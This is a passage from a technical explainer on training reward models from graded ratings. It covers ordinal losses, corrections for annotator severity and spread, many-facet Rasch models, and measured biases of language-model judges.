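To isolate the effect of the loss, the researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model twice, once with OPRM's loss and once with the Bradley-Terry loss. OPRM scored 91.3 on RewardBench, compared with 89.9 for Bradley-Terry, and was 1.1 to 2.1 points ahead on the other three benchmarks. The abstract reports larger gains of 2.9% to 7.4%, but these are over reward models built from other language models. Using the most likely rating instead of the mean rating as the reward lowered the scores by 8.7 to 17.5 points, because many responses then tied.

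If a response has one of the optional labels good, normal or bad, training concentrates its probability on ratings of 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. When the chosen response is good and the rejected one is bad, any rating from 7 to 9 beats any rating from 1 to 3, so a simple version of this loss is the same whether the chosen response gets a 7 or a 9. The final version also counts some combinations of ratings outside the two ranges, so that training again pushes the chosen response's rating up and the rejected one's down.

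For general data, the labels came from GPT-4o's scores, with manual corrections for mathematics and code. Adding them improved accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points on a benchmark of questions with checkable answers. On RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 91.3 to 88.9, mostly because of lower scores on reasoning. The researchers suspect errors in the labels.

A smaller test used labels from six human experts, who graded role-play dialogues. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these dialogues and on unlabelled general comparisons. OPRM's average score was 68.1 without the labels and 70.2 with them. A Bradley-Terry model scored 66.3 without the labels and 67.9 when it used them to weight the pairs. The labels therefore seem to help more when they are used to place each response on the scale than when they are used only to weight pairs.

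To test whether OPRM's ratings reflect absolute quality, experts picked 100 clearly good responses and 100 clearly bad ones. OPRM usually rated the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5, even when trained without quality labels. Training with the labels moved most ratings into the intended ranges, 7–9 for good responses and 1–3 for bad ones. It also cut the average gap between the model's confidence in its choice of good, normal or bad and its accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2%. GPT-4o helped produce both the training labels and the labels for this last test, so part of the improvement may come from learning to agree with GPT-4o.

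## What if annotators use the scale differently?

The ordinal likelihoods described so far give every annotator the same thresholds. If one annotator's 3 is another's 4, a response's grade depends partly on who graded it. A developer who records which annotator gave each grade can estimate many of these differences and remove them from the scores.

### Severity, spread and individual thresholds

Let ζ_(j,k) be the threshold that annotator j uses between grades k and k + 1. The ordered logit becomes

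P(z ≤ k) = σ(ζ_(j,k) − s)

Rater severity moves all of an annotator's thresholds by the same amount:

ζ_(j,k) = ζ_k + φ_j

A strict annotator has a positive φ_j and gives lower grades. Annotators also differ in spread. Someone who avoids extreme grades has thresholds that lie far apart, and someone who mostly gives 0s and 4s has thresholds that lie close together. A factor ψ_j can stretch or squeeze the thresholds around their midpoint ζ̄:

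ζ_(j,k) = ζ̄ + ψ_j · (ζ_k − ζ̄)

An annotator can also differ from others at a single threshold, for example by giving a 4 only to flawless answers. This raises only ζ_(j,3), so the model needs a separate parameter for each of that annotator's thresholds. The table shows how five annotators would grade a response with a score of 1.

| Annotator | Thresholds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
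| Standard | −2.5, −1, 0.5, 2 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 2.74 |
| Strict by 1 | −1.5, 0, 1.5, 3 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 2.15 |
| Avoids extremes (ψ = 2) | −4.75, −1.75, 1.25, 4.25 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 2.41 |
| Favours extremes (ψ = 0.5) | −1.38, −0.63, 0.13, 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 2.99 |
| Saves the 4 | −2.5, −1, 0.5, 4 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 2.52 |

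Differences in annotator severity can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose response A has a score of 1 and goes to an annotator who is lenient by 1, while response B has a score of 1.5 and goes to one who is strict by 1. The mean grade is 3.26 for A and 2.45 for B. If each annotator gives one grade, A gets the higher grade 59% of the time and B, the better response, 17%.

If the developer assigns annotators at random, differences in their severity act as extra noise. Given enough data, a reward model that ignores severities with a standard deviation of 1 would shrink its scores and thresholds by about 12% but keep the right order. Non-random assignment is more harmful. If the programmers are the strict annotators and grade all the coding answers, the network can learn to give code low scores.

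A regression model can correct for severity too, by adding a constant for each annotator, but the correction is less accurate near the ends of the scale. Leniency of 1 raises the mean grade by 0.52 for a response with a score of 1, but by only 0.21 for one with a score of 3.

### What a comparison cancels

Raising all the thresholds by φ_j has the same effect as lowering all of the annotator's impressions by φ_j. When one annotator compares A and B, both impressions fall equally:

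(s_B − φ_j) − (s_A − φ_j) = s_B − s_A

Under the Bradley-Terry model, both the lenient and the strict annotator in the example would therefore prefer B with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. When one person grades both responses, the mean grades also stay in the right order, but the size of the gap still depends on the annotator's severity. The lenient annotator's mean grades are 3.26 for A and 3.47 for B, and the strict annotator's are 2.15 and 2.45.

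A binary comparison also avoids differences in spread and individual thresholds, because the annotator never chooses a grade. Graded comparisons bring some of these differences back, since one annotator may say "much better" where another says "slightly better".

Differences in care or taste still affect comparisons. If an inattentive annotator's impressions are twice as noisy, they prefer B 56% of the time instead of 62%. An annotator who values brevity may prefer A every time, because they score the two responses differently from other annotators.

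Language models that act as judges have further biases of this kind. Katoch and colleagues estimated two of them from GPT-4's judgements on the MT-Bench benchmark. The position effect was −0.165 in log-odds, so the judge would pick the first of two equally good answers 46% of the time. The printed 95% interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, but the plus sign is probably a misprint, since an upper limit of −0.076 would put the estimate in the middle of the interval. The judge also favoured models from its own family by 0.411 in log-odds, so it would pick their answers over equally good ones from other models 60% of the time. The paper gives no interval for this second estimate.

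### Hierarchical ordered models

The simplest correction is to give each annotator a severity φ_j and estimate it along with the model's other parameters. With only a few grades per annotator, however, a run of bad responses can look like strictness. A hierarchical ordered model deals with this by treating the severities as draws from a shared distribution, usually a normal distribution with mean 0, and estimating its standard deviation from the data. This pulls each annotator's estimated severity towards the average, most strongly for those with the fewest grades.

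Suppose the severities have a standard deviation of 1, the response scores are known, and each grade provides the information calculated earlier for a score of 1. The model would keep about 48% of an annotator's apparent severity after 3 grades, 90% after 30 and 99% after 300.

Estimating separate thresholds for each annotator requires more data, especially for thresholds next to grades that the annotator rarely gives. A hierarchical model can pull these estimates towards the shared thresholds, while letting them differ more for annotators who have rated many items.

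In a reward model, the developer can add φ_j to the thresholds in the likelihood and penalise the sum of the squared φs. This penalty has the same effect as assuming that the φs follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread. After training, the developer discards the φs and keeps s, which then describes the response as an average annotator would see it.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Psychometricians often use the many-facet Rasch model for the same purpose. It extends the adjacent-category model with a term for each source of variation, or facet:

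log [P(z = k + 1) / P(z = k)] = s − d_a − φ_j − δ_k

Here d_a is how hard it is to get a high grade on attribute a, φ_j is the annotator's severity, and δ_k is the threshold between neighbouring grades. This basic version uses the same thresholds for every annotator, so it corrects for severity but not for spread or individual thresholds.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters* that when data don't fit the model, Rasch analysts take the misfit as a sign of a problem with the annotators, the questions or the concept being measured, rather than adding parameters until the fit improves. They may respond by merging grades or rewriting a question. A developer could use this approach in a pilot study to improve the rating guidelines, then train the reward model with a more flexible likelihood.

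### How many responses must annotators share?

Suppose two teams of annotators rate entirely different responses. Adding 1 to the first team's severities and to the scores of all its responses leaves every grade probability unchanged, so the ratings alone cannot show whether the first team is strict or its responses are poor. The severities can be identified only if shared responses link all the annotators, either directly or through other annotators.

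One shared response can complete the chain, but it gives a very rough estimate of the difference between two annotators' severities. For responses with scores near 1, the variance of this estimate is about 6.5 divided by the number of responses the annotators share. The standard error is therefore 2.6 with one shared response, 0.5 with about 26, and 0.25 with about 105.

Random assignment can replace some of the overlap between annotators, because two annotators with large random samples should receive responses of about the same average quality. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, about 175 separate responses per annotator would give a standard error near 0.25. A reward model also helps make annotators comparable, since it predicts similar scores for similar texts even when different people rated them.

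Corrections based on too little data can make ratings less accurate. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, a programme chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference, who reported that the organisers had tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". Conference reviewers typically score only a handful of papers, so it is hard to tell whether low scores reflect a harsh reviewer or weak papers.

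### What averaging three annotators does instead

Averaging ratings reduces the effect of severity differences but doesn't estimate them. If individual severities have a standard deviation of 1, the average severity of three random annotators has a standard deviation of 0.58. When different trios rate two responses, the difference in their average severity has a standard deviation of 0.82. If the better response leads by 0.5, its trio will be stricter than the other by enough to cancel that lead about 27% of the time.

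When the same three annotators rate both responses, their severity cancels out within the pair, but it still affects comparisons with responses that other annotators rated. HelpSteer2 keeps only the three closest annotations, which removes some of the effect by dropping outlying grades. A hierarchical model could keep those grades and correct them if the dataset records who gave each one.

### Can ratings help if the miscalibration is arbitrary?

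Real annotators may differ in more complicated ways than severity and spread. Wang and Shah consider a much harder case. Each item i has a distinct true value x_i, and reviewer j reports f_j(x_i) without noise, where f_j can be any strictly increasing function. An adversary can choose all the values and functions, but cannot control which reviewer gets which item.

In the simplest setting, two reviewers each score one of two items, and the analyst must decide which item is better. By their first theorem, no deterministic rule can guarantee a better-than-even chance of being right. Picking the higher score fails if one reviewer uses the range from 0 to 1 and the other uses 1 to 2, because the second reviewer's item always scores higher. Any rule that sometimes picks the lower score fails if both reviewers use the scale identically and give scores for which the rule picks the lower one.

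Their second theorem shows that a randomised rule does better. If the scores differ by d, the analyst picks the higher-scoring item with probability

(1 + w(d)) / 2

where w is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1, such as d / (1 + d). This rule is right more than half the time for every choice the adversary can make.

For example, suppose reviewer 1 would give the worse item 0.1 and the better one 0.3, while reviewer 2 would give them 0.7 and 0.8. If reviewer 1 rates the better item and reviewer 2 the worse one, the worse item scores higher, by 0.7 to 0.3. If they swap items, the better item scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.1. The rule picks the better item 36% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, or 53% overall. Because each reviewer would score the better item higher, a gap that favours the worse item is always smaller than the gap that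 favours the better item when the reviewers swap.

If half the reviewers score each item, none of the usual methods (the mean, the median or a count of pairwise wins) can guarantee better-than-even odds, however many reviewers there are. For instance, a single reviewer who adds a huge constant to their scores can determine which item has the higher mean. Pairing the reviewers at random, applying the randomised rule to each pair and taking a majority vote does give the guarantee.

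A further theorem covers more than two items, where each reviewer scores one randomly drawn pair and every true ranking is equally likely in advance. In this setting, Wang and Shah's method is more likely to recover the whole ranking than any method that uses only the order within each pair.

These results show that, contrary to common belief, uncalibrated scores contain useful information beyond their order. But they are a poor guide to training a reward model. In a simulation with two perfectly calibrated reviewers, the randomised rule removed about 25% of the errors that guessing would make, while picking the higher score would have removed all of them. With one biased reviewer, the randomised rule removed about 9% and picking the higher score removed none. Annotators are not adversaries, so a roughly correct severity model will usually do much better than the randomised rule.

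Five-point grades also violate the assumption that the functions are strictly increasing, because two different responses can both get a 3. The randomised rule still never does worse than guessing, but it does no better when each annotator would give both responses the same grade.

### The cost of unknown thresholds

Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025) study coarse grades in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*. They assume that n items have random scores between 0 and 1, and that all users agree on the order. Each user has one unknown, random threshold and gives a thumbs-up exactly when an item's score is above it. The ratings have no noise, and the platform can choose which items to show each user.

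A user can distinguish two items only if their threshold lies between the items' scores. Separating every pair therefore requires a threshold in every gap, and some gaps may be tiny. The expected number of users needed for a perfect ranking is infinite, even with two items.

Villemaud and colleagues then ask how many users an almost perfect ranking needs. They measure the uncertainty by taking the two most different rankings that fit the ratings and adding up how many places each item moves between them. If the number of users m grows faster than n, the expected total is approximately

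(2n² / m) · D

where D measures the mismatch between the distributions of scores and thresholds. To keep this total constant as n grows, the number of users has to grow in proportion to n². With 100 items and D = 1, about 10,000 users would bring the total down to 2, the same as swapping two neighbours. A standard sorting algorithm needs fewer than 600 noiseless comparisons to rank 100 items perfectly.

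D equals 1 when scores and thresholds have the same distribution, and is larger otherwise. If the scores are concentrated near the top with density 3x² while the thresholds are uniform, D is 1.8. This is another reason to use a harder rating scale when most responses are already good.

For a scale with several grades, Villemaud and colleagues assume that all of a user's thresholds are independent random draws. Five grades give each user four thresholds, so the required number of users falls by a factor of four, to 2,500 in the example. Real annotators who follow the same guidelines probably have similar thresholds, so the number would fall by less.

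Differences in severity are useful in this model because annotators who all had the same thresholds could never separate two responses in the same interval. Ordered logit doesn't need these differences, because noise in the annotators' impressions sometimes pushes the better response over the next threshold.

Noise also weakens the case against ratings, because the large advantage of comparisons in this theory depends on every comparison being right. With the noise levels used earlier, two responses whose scores are near 1 and differ by 0.1 are hard to distinguish with either method. The standard error falls to 0.1 only after about 400 Bradley-Terry comparisons or 650 ratings of each response. Comparisons still have a real advantage, but it is much smaller than the gap between 600 and 10,000.

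### How severe are language models as raters?

Developers increasingly use language models to produce ratings, and many-facet Rasch models can show how these ratings differ from people's. Sachdeva and Boudol used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. They put the same questions to nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B.

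To measure severity, the researchers used 70 comments with more than 200 human annotations each. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from the human annotations, then estimated each model's severity and the thresholds. All nine models were less severe than the median human, which here means more likely to rate a comment as hateful. The estimates ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring grades were about three times GPT-5.4's.

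A model's severity could change with how the questions were presented. Reversing their order made four of the nine models significantly stricter, changing the odds by factors of 1.31 to 1.84. Asking MiniMax M2.5 the questions one at a time moved its severity from −0.40 to −1.03.

Severity also depended on the content. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 differed significantly from what the model's overall severity would predict. The models had a low threshold for applying the general label "hate speech" but a high one for saying that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Only two of the nine models labelled a comment telling an immigrant to learn the language as dehumanising, compared with 65% of people. In a further test on 5,990 comments, severity often varied with the group the comment was about, and all nine models had a lower threshold for rating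 comments about Muslims as hateful.

### Disordered thresholds

Sachdeva and Boudol also fitted a scale to the language models' ratings alone. The comments' scores on this scale had a rank correlation of 0.92 with their scores on the human scale. But for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were badly out of order, so some middle answers were never the most likely. The models' ratings for violence still agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, where 1 means perfect agreement). High agreement therefore does not show that raters are using all the answers as intended.

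The models' thresholds may be out of order more because of the questions than because of the models. Whether a comment calls for mass killing is nearly a yes-or-no question, and when the corpus was built, its five answers were merged into two because people's thresholds were out of order too. An ordered logit would hide the disorder because it forces thresholds to stay in order, so a developer who uses one should look for answers with very narrow intervals instead.

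### Which summaries are hard to judge?

Two groups of raters can agree about average quality but disagree about particular responses. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* tests this with 1,600 news summaries. Eight people and 17 open-weight language models of up to 14 billion parameters rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted one many-facet Rasch model to the people's ratings and another to the language models' ratings.

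The two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.371. For each summary on each attribute, the researchers then calculated the average distance between the ratings and the fitted model's predictions, which they call residual hardness. Its correlation between people and language models was only 0.089.

Using only the three expert annotators and the seven language models with at least 7 billion parameters raised the correlation for quality to 0.688, but the correlation for hardness stayed at 0.092. Noise may explain part of the weak correlation for hardness, because the average of three experts' deviations is not a reliable measure of how hard a summary is to judge. Comparing two halves of the human panel would show how high the correlation could be.

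The differences between attributes are more informative. The researchers called a case hard if its residual hardness was above the median for that group of raters. On consistency, which requires checking a summary against its source, 75% of cases were hard for the language models and 51% for people. On coherence, 35% were hard for the language models and 57% for people. Correcting for severity cannot remove these differences, because they were calculated after the model had accounted for it. The model also required the fitted thresholds to be in order, so this study could not detect the disordered thresholds that Sachdeva and Boudol found.

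### Translating a language model's grades into human grades

The method that Maia Polo and colleagues use to correct language-model judges covers all three kinds of difference between raters. It gives people and the judge separate thresholds and relates their latent scores by

s_judge = β · s_human + γ · x

where x describes features of the response, such as its length. The separate thresholds allow for differences in severity and for individual quirks, the slope β allows for spread, and γ captures biases that depend on content.

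The researchers fitted the simplest version, which leaves out the features, to only 20 to 320 human labels. On BigGen Bench's five-grade ratings, it clearly beat a standard logistic regression on the judges' raw probabilities, probably because the ordinal model has fewer parameters to learn from so few labels.

Among the features included in the model, length stood out. At the same human score, a BigGen Bench response one standard deviation longer got a latent score 0.39 lower from GPT-4.1 and 0.83 lower from GPT-4.1-nano. These estimates are relative to human scores, so they are compatible with the common finding that language-model judges favour long answers, including the positive length effect that Katoch and colleagues report for GPT-4. A judge can give longer answers higher scores and still reward length less than people do. The estimates are associations, so other qualities of long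 responses could explain some of the effect.

### Synthetic ratings for reward models

None of these studies trained a reward model on the ratings, so we can only infer what their findings mean for synthetic training data. Constant severity should do little harm if all the ratings come from one language model with one prompt, because the thresholds absorb it and the ranking stays the same. The developer would still need human ratings to learn which predicted grade people would call "mostly helpful".

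Mixing ratings from different sources is riskier. If people rate the coding answers and a lenient language model rates everything else, a reward model with shared thresholds will undervalue code. The developer can avoid this by giving each source its own thresholds and having both rate some of the same responses. Changing the language model's prompt can change how harshly it rates, so each version of the prompt should count as a separate rater.

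Biases that depend on content are harder to remove. A reward model trained only on synthetic ratings learns all of β · s_human + γ · x as if it were quality. More synthetic ratings only make it learn the bias more precisely. Adding more language models may not help much, because Maia Polo and colleagues found that the six judges had largely similar biases.

A developer could instead train on both kinds of rating, with one likelihood for each:

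human grades: P(z ≤ k) = σ(ζ_k − s)

synthetic grades: P(z ≤ k) = σ(η_k − β · s − γ · x)

The reward is s, and the synthetic thresholds η_k, the slope β and the bias term γ · x are used only during training. The human ratings must cover responses that vary in the features x, or the model cannot separate the judge's bias from real quality. A few dozen human labels may be enough to correct the thresholds and slope, but estimating many content biases will take far more.
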